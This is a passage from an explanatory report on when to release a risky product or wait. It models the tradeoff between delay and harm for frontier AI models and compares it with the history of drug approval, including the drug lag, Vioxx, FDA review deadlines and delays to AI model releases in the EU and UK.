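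The inequality assumes that the developer can fix a defect without further delay. If a repair instead keeps the product off the market for six weeks, users lose those six weeks whether the defect is found before or after release, so the repair time doesn't affect the comparison. It matters more that the inequality leaves out false alarms, which delay good products, and assumes that the rest of the world doesn't change during the wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI lab that pauses development to do safety research. The lab remains exposed to the dangers of its current level of capability, so a month's pause is worthwhile only if the protection gained outweighs the risk from that month of exposure.

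### Releasing to some users first

A developer can also release to a fraction *f* of users during the remaining *T* weeks of testing. Users then lose only (1 − *f*)*bT*. If harm is proportional to the number of users, a defect caught during this stage does only a fraction *f* of the damage it would have done in a full release.

If early use reveals nothing that testing wouldn't, this is just a mixture of releasing and waiting, and one of those two will be at least as good. Staging comes out ahead when early users run into defects that testers would miss. Let *r* be the chance that testing and early use together find the defect in time. The expected cost of staging is

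(1 − *f*)*bT* + *p*(*hD* + *K*)(1 − *r*(1 − *f*))

The table uses the earlier numbers, with a tenth of users in the first stage and *r* = 0.8. Its values include both harm and lost benefit, so lower is better.

| | Release to all now | Hold for 4 weeks | Release to 10% for 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K* = 1,000, grows with users | 60 | 70 | 53 |
| *K* = 2,000, grows with users | 110 | 95 | 67 |
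| *K* = 1,000, one misuse is enough | 60 | 70 | 89 |
| *K* = 2,000, one misuse is enough | 110 | 95 | 139 |

In the last two rows, a single person with access can cause all of *K*, for instance by using a model to make a pathogen, and at least one of the early users will do so if the defect allows it. Staging is the worst choice in these rows because it withholds the product from 90 percent of users, which loses 36 units of benefit, and prevents only 7 units of ordinary harm.

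Those rows assume that the first tenth of users includes someone dangerous. If there are *m* dangerous users and the developer picks a fraction *f* of all users at random for early access, the chance of including at least one dangerous user is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ. For a tenth of users, the chance is 10 percent with one dangerous user, 65 percent with ten and over 99 percent with fifty. A small random sample therefore protects well against a harm that very few people would cause, but hardly at all if many people are trying to cause it.

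Software companies already automate this tradeoff for cases where harm adds up across users. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) describes a method that sets a limit on total harm, then chooses what percentage of users receive the release at each stage so that the probability of reaching the limit stays low. The method doesn't help if the first bad event could do enough harm to reach the limit.

Choosing who gets early access can work better than limiting how many people get it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a lab whose new AI system can find software flaws. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it, while attackers need only a working exploit. Giving both sides the system at once speeds up both, but attackers still have fewer steps to complete. Giving it to defenders first provides a head start, and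 the best length for that head start depends on balancing its benefit against the harm of delaying general release. A panel of language models estimated each side's abilities, so the result is better evidence for giving defenders access first than for any particular length of head start.

Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the head start can also fail if defenders don't finish deploying their protection before the public release and before attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere. In the paper's baseline, a sophisticated attacker takes about 1.05 years on average to get such a model. If a defender needs three months on average and the head start lasts three months, the chance of finishing in time is only about 57 percent.

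### Harm that nobody can undo

The split between *hD* and *K* depends on whether the developer can recall the product. Suppose a defect does 20 units of harm a week and people notice it after ten weeks, which gives the 200 in the example. If the developer can then switch the product off at once, *K* is zero. Waiting prevents only 5 units of expected harm at a cost of 40, so the developer should release. If copies with the same defect are already on thousands of private computers and the harm continues for another hundred weeks, *K* is 2,000 and the developer should wait. This is why open weights, the model files that anyone can download and keep, need stronger evidence before release than a model the developer runs on its own servers.

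Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open. Waiting has option value because a developer that holds a product back this month can still release it next month, with whatever it has learned in between, but cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) treats research as irreversible in the same way, since people who have learned to build bombs will always have that knowledge.

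In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning about a risky technology by doing, as people use more of it, from learning by waiting, as time passes and side effects appear. Learning by doing risks irreversible expansion, while learning by waiting postpones the benefits. They propose a cap on how far a company may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. A company that scales up more slowly than the cap allows keeps its option to stop.

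### How strict a drug trial should be

A regulator makes a similar trade-off when it decides how strong a trial's evidence must be. The conventional threshold allows a 2.5 percent chance of approving an ineffective drug. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the threshold that would minimise total expected harm for each disease. For pancreatic cancer it was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, about ten times the conventional figure. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, which is stricter than the convention.

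An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) sets out the method. They score each disease's severity from 0 to 1, adding its deaths to the years people live with disability and dividing by the number of people affected. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, and the side effects of medical treatment score 0.07 by the same formula. Rejecting a drug that works for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as harmful per patient as approving one that doesn't. Larger trials also cause harm, because recruiting more patients delays an effective drug for everyone. In the model, the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each arm does 4 percent as much harm as rejecting the drug outright.

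| Disease | Severity | Best threshold for a false positive | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

By the same calculation, the conventional 2.5 percent threshold, with a 90 percent chance of detecting a working drug, would be right for a mild and rare disease, with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients.

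These thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that half of all drugs entering such a trial work. That looks too high, given how few drugs move on from Phase 3, though companies drop drugs for other reasons too. If 30 percent work, the 2015 formula gives a threshold of about 11 percent for pancreatic cancer. The model therefore still supports a threshold far looser than 2.5 percent, but by a smaller margin. It also uses the same side-effect score for every drug, although cancer drugs are often more toxic than most.

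It would be hard to weigh the cost of waiting against the harm of early release for a frontier model. A drug goes to patients with a particular disease of known severity, while the same AI model writes birthday poems and audits hospital software. A single threshold for general release would be too strict for some of those uses and too loose for others.

### Approval, withdrawal and liability

Montazerhodjat and Lo treat approval as final. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) let the decision-maker keep learning after release and withdraw the product if necessary. Each decision depends on how strong the current belief is that the product is good. Before release, the developer pays for tests that raise or lower this belief. Testing continues until the belief falls below a lower limit, when it is best to abandon the product, or rises above an upper limit,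 when it is best to release it. After release, use of the product provides more evidence at no direct cost, and it is best to withdraw the product if the belief falls below a third limit.

In this model, an unregulated company earns the same whether its product is good or bad, so it releases the product at once and never withdraws it. A regulator can make the company pay for harm or order withdrawals, and can also require approval before sale. The best combination depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to others rather than to the company.

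Under the release-or-wait inequality, a company that receives a share *c* of the benefit and pays for a share *a* of the harm will wait when *p* · *s* · *a*(*hD* + *K*) > *cbT*. When *a* and *c* are equal, they cancel out, and the company makes the choice that is best overall. If it pays for all the harm but receives only 60 percent of the benefit, then with *K* = 1,000 it compares 30 with 24 and waits, although releasing would be better overall. If it still receives 60 percent of the benefit but pays for only 30 percent of the harm, then with *K* = 2,000 it compares 16.5 with 24 and releases, although waiting would be better overall.

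Henry and colleagues conclude that a regulator should shield a company from liability when others gain a lot from its success, and should also set lenient standards for approval and withdrawal. Otherwise the company may give up on testing a useful product. When others gain little, the company should remain liable, because it would otherwise persist too long with doubtful products. Henry and colleagues apply the first case to COVID-19 vaccines, for which several governments granted companies legal indemnity.

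They note that the Boeing 737 MAX was certified after less than two years of testing, while drugs take an average of twelve years from pre-clinical testing to approval, and suggest that aviation relies more on the threat of liability. But two of those planes then crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. Liability can give a company a reason to be careful, but the company pays compensation only after the harm, and it can't fully cover a disaster that costs more than it owns.

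The model also has no *K*. It assumes that a bad product does harm only while it is on sale. This assumption fits many drugs and most hosted AI services better than it fits downloadable weights.

### Slow adoption, or learning by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) centers on irreversible harm. It models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, some sectors that adopted it can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe. In the model, a sector should adopt once its yearly gain exceeds the chance of disaster that year, times the chance that the sector then can't switch back, times the loss if it can't.

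In their worked example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the technology at that point can't escape the damage, which ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If no disaster occurs in the first 20 years, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years without one it falls to about 3 percent. The least dangerous sectors adopt first, and full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

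If the technology grows 1.8 percentage points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Adoption is slower partly because the model assumes that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay matters less by comparison. When the potential damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead favours faster adoption.

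The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is little to gain from adopting it quickly. If it were twice as productive from the first day, the same formula would give immediate adoption in about a quarter of sectors in the slower-growth case, instead of none. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are, and add that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

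They also assume that society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops this assumption. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harmful AI system in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so society learns nothing if everyone waits.

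Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period, a harmful system causes damage of 40, and second-period results count for 90 percent as much as first-period ones. If there is a 30 percent chance that the system is harmful, using it for one period loses 2 on average (10 − 0.3 × 40). But full use reveals whether the system is harmful. In the 70 percent of cases where it isn't, people keep using it and gain another 10. That adds 6.3 on average (0.9 × 0.7 × 10), so adoption has an expected net gain of 4.3, provided people can stop using a system that turns out to be harmful.

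If adopters can't stop, the best level of first-period adoption is partial. With a 20 percent chance of harm, the prospect of learning lowers that level from 100 percent to about 69 percent. With a 26 percent chance, it raises the level from zero to about 47 percent. (These numbers come from Gans's expected-value equations because two of the solutions printed in the January 2024 manuscript contain algebra errors.) The table gives his general results for how learning changes first-period adoption, compared with a world in which nobody can learn.

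| | People can stop using AI | People cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| Learning in the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

An optimist here is someone who would adopt a product on present evidence. Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman therefore depends on whether laboratory tests can reveal a product's harms and whether anyone can undo its release. His reasoning applies well to bromfenac, because doctors could learn about its liver damage only from use and the maker could withdraw it.

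His model fits catastrophic misuse badly because in it, a small amount of adoption does a small amount of harm and gives an early warning. When one misuse is enough to cause *K*, there may be no warning before the catastrophe. Near misses and milder misuse of the same ability can provide one, but a developer that relies on them is assuming that they will come first.

### Who supplies the numbers

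The people best placed to estimate *p* and *K* often have an interest in the result. A pharmaceutical company knows its drug better than the FDA does, and an AI developer knows its model better than any outside tester. An honest developer that believes in its product may still underestimate both values.

Regulation can even discourage a company from investigating whether its product is harmful. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that divides its resources between building a product and investigating its harms, and a regulator that acts only once the product is on the market. When expected harm is modest, the regulator allows the product unless someone proves harm, so investigating can only expose the company to a fine. When expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless someone establishes how harmful it is, and then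 sets a fine that takes all the company's profit, so the company again gains nothing by investigating. To get the company to investigate, the regulator has to accept some decisions that are inefficient in themselves, such as lower fines for serious harms that the company has disclosed.

The model covers products that nobody can easily modify. An AI developer that finds a fault before release can often fix it and avoid the fine, so it should have a stronger incentive to look for faults than a firm in the model. The model still applies to faults the developer can't fix.

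### When nobody knows the probability

Researchers studying a new painkiller can at least start with the record of similar drugs. Economists use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations like a new kind of AI risk, where there may be no such record and experts' estimates of *p* differ by factors of a hundred or more.

One response is to solve the inequality for the probability of a defect above which waiting is the better choice. That threshold is 3.6 percent when *K* = 2,000 and 6.7 percent when *K* = 1,000, and people can usefully argue about whether the actual chance is above or below figures like these. When *K* is a million, the threshold drops to about 1 in 12,500. No evaluation in a three-week window can show that the chance of a hidden catastrophic defect is smaller than that, so a large enough *K* would always justify another four weeks of testing, even after earlier extensions.

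Planning for the worst case doesn't remove the need to estimate how likely harm is. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that their adjustable cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, but the worst case they consider covers what a company might privately know and want, and their regulator still starts with a probability that the technology is harmful.

The result depends just as much on values. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Counting only the interests of people alive now, who will all die eventually without it, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. If only expected years matter, someone with 40 years left should accept a 97 percent chance of dying for a 3 percent chance of gaining 1,400 years, since 3 percent of 1,400 is 42. Few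 people would take that bet, and fewer would think it fair to take it for everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman give nearly the opposite advice, but they assume a smaller disaster, a household that discounts the future at 4 percent a year, and no one whose life depends on the technology arriving soon.

### Harm to people who never chose the product

All these sums add one person's gain to another's loss. This is easier to defend for drugs, because the patient who risks the side effects is usually the one who might get better. A patient with pancreatic cancer can weigh that risk against the possible benefit, and may accept a much larger *p* than a regulator would. The inequality is then close to describing a choice that the patient could make.

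With AI, much of the harm from early release falls on people who never used the model. Someone whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack had no say in the release and may have gained nothing from it. Comparing total harms and benefits hides this, and so does asking users whether they accept the risk.

Outsiders can also be worse off if the developer waits. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute for a withheld model faster than ordinary defenders do. After a year, about 61 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would have one, so an open release would add more to the defenders' abilities than to the attackers'. Less capable criminals, however, have almost no other way to get such a model and would gain nearly its full benefit from an open release. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to open weights with few restrictions,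 and finds that each is best for some plausible inputs. How often each is best depends strongly on the ranges chosen for those inputs.

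## What delay has cost for drugs and for AI models

A decision-maker choosing between waiting and releasing needs an estimate of the benefit people lose during the wait. Researchers have tried to estimate that loss for drugs since the early 1970s, often by comparing countries where the same drugs went on sale at different times. They have only recently begun to record delays for AI models.

### The drug lag

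Critics of the FDA use the term "drug lag" for the delay between a drug's availability in one country and its approval in another. Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, compared the drugs that reached the two markets between 1962 and 1971. Wardell, a pharmacologist, considered British and American medicine comparable. He also assumed, as Seidman explains in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), that the two countries had regulated drugs much more similarly before the 1962 amendments than afterwards. British regulators concentrated on safety and left most questions of effectiveness to doctors.

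Wardell and Lasagna's 1975 book, *Regulation and Drug Development*, has the fullest version of the figures. Of the 180 new drugs it covers, 14 went on sale in both countries in the same year. The table shows the other 166.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in both countries, but here first | 43 drugs | 25 drugs |
| Average lead | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| Sold only here by the end of 1971 | 77 drugs | 21 drugs |
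| Average time on sale by then | 3.3 years | 3.2 years |

Multiplying drugs by years gives Britain 376 "drug-years" of earlier or exclusive access and the United States 127.

That count gives every drug equal weight, so Wardell also reviewed the medical evidence on individual drugs. The British lead was clearest in drugs for the heart, lungs and digestive system. In cancer, the two countries had about the same number of exclusive drugs, and none stood out as very good or very bad. The United States was the 51st country to get rifampin, one of the least toxic of the highly effective tuberculosis drugs, when the disease still killed about 6,000 Americans a year.

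Wardell also asked British asthma specialists what would happen to the last ten patients they had treated with either of two newer inhaled drugs if both drugs became unavailable. They expected nearly half the patients to have worse control of their asthma and 19 percent to have a worse long-term outlook. These were only doctors' impressions, but they concerned effects on patients rather than the number of drugs on a list.

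The gap narrowed in some areas during the 1970s, and in 1974 Wardell told Congress that the FDA had improved markedly. But *The drug lag*, an update for 1977 to 1987, found Britain ahead by an average of 1.9 years in both the earlier and the later part of the period. By then 70 drugs were available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States, a much smaller difference than in Wardell's first count.

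### Counting deaths from delay

Wardell and Lasagna tried to estimate how many people died because the United States was late to approve a safer sleeping pill. Britain had a benzodiazepine sleeping pill, which is much safer in an overdose than a barbiturate, five years before the United States did. American records for two years around that time showed 1,514 accidental deaths from sedatives and sleeping pills, which implies at least 3,700 over five years. But not everyone would have switched to the safer drug. In New Zealand, where health officials recommended a benzodiazepine sleeping pill, it made up a third of sleeping-pill use, so Wardell and Lasagna judged that a third of the deaths, or roughly 1,200, were preventable. They thought the records missed many deaths, so the true number could be higher. The drug-lag entry at Econlib, an online economics library, still repeats the full 3,700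 as the number of Americans who may have died because approval came late.

The beta-blocker case has similar problems. Propranolol, an early beta-blocker, reached the American market in 1968, three years after it reached Britain's. The FDA first approved it only for relatively minor uses, added angina (chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart) in 1973, and had still not added high blood pressure by 1975. American doctors could still prescribe the drug for these conditions, but without the manufacturer's instructions and with a weaker defence if a patient sued. A 1971 guide from the American Medical Association described its use in angina. Some patients therefore got the drug years before the FDA approved it for their condition, though nobody knows how many.

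Part of the delay occurred because investigators suspected that beta-blockers caused tumours in one strain of mouse, and large American trials of every beta-blocker except propranolol stopped for a time. Another cause was a single FDA official who, agency staff told Seidman, had been able to block heart drugs and believed there were already enough of them. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972.

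Wardell's estimate of at least 10,000 lives saved a year, in *More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979), is for a different beta-blocker, practolol, and assumes that doctors had it and used it optimally in heart-attack patients. Optimal use is a generous assumption, since approval was not enough to get beta-blockers to everyone who needed them. More than twenty years later, when the drugs were cheap generics, UCSF (2000) reported a projection that giving them to all suitable heart-attack survivors, about 400,000 people a year, could save thousands more lives. The FDA used practolol's toxicity to illustrate what the lag had spared Americans. Wardell replied that the toxicity was controllable and small compared with the lives at stake.

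Estimates like these can also mislead if they start from drugs that turned out well. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* asks how many people died yesterday if a newly approved drug will start saving lives tomorrow. The question is fair, but a regulator that released this drug two years earlier would also have released others that later trials showed to be useless or harmful. The estimate has to subtract the harm those drugs would have done. Wardell's comparison is better in this respect because it includes every new drug, good or bad, sold in Britain in the areas he studied.

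Even there, it was hard to establish what caused the harm. Deaths from asthma rose in Britain in the early and mid-1960s, especially among young people, and researchers blamed excessive use of inhalers. Wardell and Lasagna argue that poor monitoring was to blame rather than new drugs as such, since deaths began to rise before the one new inhaled drug then available was widely sold. They conclude that the United States lost more than it gained from its caution, but this is a judgement about many such cases, made without a full count of deaths on either side.

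### Fewer new drugs after 1962

A comparison with Britain covers only drugs that companies developed. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to include the drugs that companies never developed because the 1962 amendments had made testing so expensive. According to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), he used market trends from before 1962 to predict that 41 new drugs a year would have appeared without the amendments. The actual number was about 16. New drugs in the United States also fell by 54 percent relative to Britain.

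Peltzman estimated that the amendments cost consumers a net $250 to $350 million a year, which he compared to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases. Fewer drugs would be no loss if the missing ones didn't work, so he checked whether companies had been fooling doctors into buying useless drugs. If they had, sales would drop as doctors found out. He compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference. From this he estimated that the amendments saved consumers only about $100 million a year in wasted purchases. He put the cost of fewer drugs and less information at $300 to $400 million a year, and the cost of weaker competition at about $50 million.

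The FDA answered Peltzman at Senate hearings in 1973, which Seidman describes. Officials said that the decline had begun before 1962. Peltzman's model already allowed for that, since it tied the number of new drugs to growth in demand, and he found that this relationship changed with the amendments. Officials also said that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about level for 22 years, and that the lost drugs were therefore mostly of little value. Peltzman later replied that "important" was a subjective label, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list did show a significant fall.

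The sales figures can support either side. New drugs earned more on average after 1962, as one would expect if companies had dropped the weakest candidates. But new drugs' share of all prescription drug sales fell from 20 percent in 1957–61 to 5.5 percent in 1967–71, which is hard to explain if companies had dropped only trivial drugs.

The FDA also argued that American patients had a good alternative to every drug they lacked. For practolol and a related drug, the alternative was propranolol. It worked for most people, but some patients with asthma or heart failure couldn't tolerate it and could take the other two.

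A more serious weakness is that Peltzman judged a drug's worth by how much doctors prescribed it. Patients don't choose their own prescriptions, and a doctor who sees a few dozen cases can't easily tell whether a drug works or the patients would have recovered anyway. Doctors also got much of their information from the manufacturers. If they kept prescribing a useless drug for four years, Peltzman's method would count it as useful. The fall in the number of new drugs is therefore much better established than the value he put on it. FDA officials told the senators that the benefits of regulation far outweighed the costs, but they hadn't measured either.

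### Patients demand faster approval

In the 1970s, economists, pharmacologists and drug companies made most of the public case against delay. In the 1980s, people with AIDS began making it too. They had few treatments for a fatal disease and could name the experimental drugs they wanted, so senators could no longer treat the drug lag as an abstract economic problem. According to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay, more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside FDA headquarters in 1988.

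In October of that year the FDA issued rules to make drugs for life-threatening illnesses available sooner, in some cases by allowing approval after Phase 2 trials. Officials had been working on the rules before the protest, so the protest was not the only cause. Getting a drug before approval was still difficult. According to Econlib, insurers often resist paying for unapproved drugs, and manufacturers have little incentive to supply them because they may charge only enough to recover their costs.

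### Faster review and the Vioxx problem

In 1992 Congress passed a law under which companies pay fees for drug reviews and the FDA works to deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated the value of the faster reviews in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008). They used drug sales to estimate how much buyers and sellers gained from having each drug on the market, and review times to estimate how much earlier those gains arrived. They estimated that companies gained $7 to $11 billion and consumers $7 to $20 billion, and converted the total into 140,000 to 310,000 life-years.

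They compared this with a loss of at most about 56,000 life-years from unsafe drugs. They called that figure an extreme upper bound because they attributed every safety withdrawal since the law took effect to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

The published range for the gain, 140,000 to 310,000 life-years, comes from dividing $14 to $31 billion by $100,000 per life-year. Between a third and a half of that money is company profit. If only consumers' gains count, the range falls to 70,000 to 200,000 life-years. If each life-year is also valued at $300,000, the range falls to between 23,000 and 67,000, which no longer clearly exceeds the loss.

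The loss is even less certain, mainly because of Vioxx. Philipson and colleagues counted 1,349 deaths from the drug, using reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA, but most side effects are never reported. David Graham and colleagues compared heart attacks among patients of a large Californian health plan who took Vioxx or other painkillers, then applied the difference to all American prescriptions. They estimated 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks, of which 44 percent were fatal, or about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. At 16.2 years of life lost per death, the average that Philipson and colleagues used, that is between 627,000 and 998,000 life-years lost to Vioxx alone.

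If the 1992 law was responsible for all of that loss, it did more harm than good. But the FDA might still have approved Vioxx under the old system, but later. If the law put Vioxx on sale a year earlier and didn't change when Merck withdrew it, the law accounts for one of the drug's roughly five years on the market. Its share of the loss is then about a fifth, or 125,000 to 200,000 life-years, which is close to the estimated gain. So the study is good evidence that faster review brought large benefits, but weak evidence that those benefits exceeded the harm.

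Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, dismissed Graham's figures because they came from a mathematical model, saying "These are not real deaths". Defenders of the FDA could make the same objection to Wardell's figure of 10,000 lives, because any national total of deaths from Vioxx or from the lack of a beta-blocker is an estimate.

### When AI models arrive late

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has compiled the nearest AI equivalent to Wardell's tables. Its *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Eleven percent of these releases reached the European Union later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the United Kingdom was 7 percent. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

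European users seldom had to wait for the best model available, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models on a single scale. UK users never had to, and EU users had to only once, in 2024, when the web app for Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late while the model was ranked first. European software developers could still use it from the first day through Anthropic's programming interface, so the delay mostly affected people who wanted to chat with it directly.

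GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. People usually blame the Digital Markets Act, the AI Act and the EU's data protection rules (Euronews, 2026). GovAI found that data protection was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training models with personal data. It also found that models handling images, sound or video faced more difficulty than text models. The UK has broadly similar data protection law but had fewer delays, probably because EU regulators enforced their rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how those rules applied.

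The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. That is weak evidence about future delays, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models were in force for only ten months of the period and could not be enforced until August 2026.

Delays became less common. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model was delayed in either market. Some models, including Claude Mythos, were released only to selected organisations. US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable, which had been widely available. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than their own regulation.

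Besides leaving the causes uncertain, GovAI's method counts a minor update as much as a major new model, and a model that never arrived as much as one that arrived a few weeks late, so 11 percent of releases may represent far more or far less than 11 percent of the value. It also measures delay from the American launch date. If a developer spends two extra months testing a model and then releases it everywhere at once, the method records no delay, even though users everywhere waited two months longer.

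### What a late model costs

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* uses the beta-blocker history as a warning against requiring approval for AI models. It argues that delaying a frontier model could be worse than delaying a drug, because the same model might help read scans, find software flaws and speed up research, and a delay would hold back all of that work. These benefits are plausible, but the essay does not estimate how much a delay would reduce any of them.

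The loss from delay may be small if people already have something nearly as good. Delaying a slightly better chatbot by a few weeks is more like delaying an antihistamine than delaying a treatment for AIDS. In the release-or-wait example with the smaller irreversible harm, a four-week wait prevented 30 units of harm but lost 40 units of benefit, 10 for each week. If users already have a model worth 9 units a week, the wait loses only 4 units and still prevents 30 units of harm, so the developer should wait.

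This reasoning fails when the new model is the first that can do a particular job, because the older one can't replace it. People may also turn to something worse while they wait. Mulligan argues that any estimate of the cost of drug delay should include the unproven remedies people take before an approved one is available. The AI equivalent would be a company using a model with weaker safeguards because the better one isn't out yet.

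Delay can do the most harm in computer security. Suppose defenders need three months with a new model to find and repair their software's flaws, and attackers will get an equally good model from another source in four months. If defenders get the model now, they finish with a month to spare. If they get it a month late, they finish just in time. Each further month of delay leaves their systems exposed for another month, so a six-month delay exposes them for five months.

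The four months are invented, but the real interval may be shrinking. The European think tank CEPS (2026) cites a finding by the consultancy PwC that the time between a model's release and its use in attacks fell dramatically during 2025. But if attackers can't get a similar model elsewhere, holding the model back delays them too. CEPS says Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public while sharing it with defenders could become a new norm. This approach removes much of the harm from delay for the organisations Anthropic selects, but a small hospital outside the programme still has to wait, and may be attacked by people who already have a similar model.

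No one has yet measured the lives or economic output lost because an AI model came out late. GovAI's figures show only how often models were delayed, as Wardell's first tables did for drugs. Researchers could look for a loss by comparing the work of people in Paris and London during the 71-day gap, since Londoners had the Claude 3 Opus web app from the start. But other good models were on sale in both cities, and developers in both could use Opus itself, so the effect of the delay would have to be large to show up in ten weeks of data.

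## How deadlines and competition cut testing time

The faster drug reviews whose value Philipson and colleagues estimated began with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Under this law, companies pay the FDA a fee when they apply for approval. The agency uses the money to hire more reviewers and, in return, commits to deadlines. The people who test a frontier model have no such timetable and get whatever time is left before a launch date, which the developer chooses while watching what its rivals release.

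### User fees and review deadlines

The FDA sets out the deadlines in letters to Congress. It first promised to act on 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months and on 90 percent of priority applications, for drugs that promise a large advance, within six. It later cut the standard goal to ten months. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. The average can exceed the goal because the goal covers one round of review, and some drugs need several. No law requires the FDA to meet its goals, but it needs the fee programme to keep paying its reviewers, and Congress must renew the programme every five years.

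A reviewer can meet the deadline by approving the drug or by sending the company a letter that lists what is missing, but the letter usually leads to another round of review that takes months. Suppose a reviewer close to the deadline sees a 20 percent chance that a drug has a serious hidden problem, which would do 1,000 units of harm. With two more weeks, the reviewer would have a 50 percent chance of finding the problem if it exists, and patients gain 10 units a week from having the drug. Waiting two weeks would prevent 100 units of expected harm (0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000) and lose 20 units of benefit, so the reviewer should take the two weeks.

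If the reviewer can only approve the drug today or start a new 26-week round, the reviewer should approve it today. A new round would lose 260 units of benefit and, even if it always found the problem, would prevent only 200 units of expected harm. The deadline has ruled out the best choice, a short delay. Real reviewers have a little more room. They can miss the goal for one application in ten, and the FDA can add three months if the company submits major new material.

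### Approvals just before the deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, looked for signs that deadlines lead to worse decisions. They found that after the 1992 law, the FDA's approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time.

| What happened to the drug later | Odds ratio for deadline approvals | 95% confidence interval |
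|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New boxed warning, the most severe kind on a US label | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2 percent of the other drugs eventually left the market for safety reasons, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10 percent of the deadline drugs did. The estimate is very imprecise because safety withdrawals are rare. Assuming the same 2 percent, the confidence interval runs from under 3 percent to about 36 percent.

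Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple of the FDA wrote to the journal that year that the data contained errors. They also disputed the association after reanalyzing it with the agency's own records. The original researchers corrected their data and reported that the association was weaker than first published but still there. The odds ratios in the table are from before this correction, so they are probably too high.

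A follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found that decisions piled up before deadlines. It linked approvals made just before a deadline to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review. This paper also drew a reply, *Time Enough for Safety*, in which Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli object to its analysis. Two of these critics were among the three people who signed the FDA's 2008 letter.

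Even with perfect data, the association wouldn't prove that rushing causes harm. Reviewers can approve a clearly good drug early, but they need longer for a doubtful one. Doubtful drugs would then collect near the deadline even if nobody hurried, and they would cause more trouble later no matter when the FDA approved them. The comparison group counts against this explanation because it includes drugs approved after the deadline, many of which must also have been hard cases. But reviewers had extra time for those drugs, and some companies had supplied extra data, so the two groups differ in more than deadline pressure.

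### Fast reviews and rushed decisions

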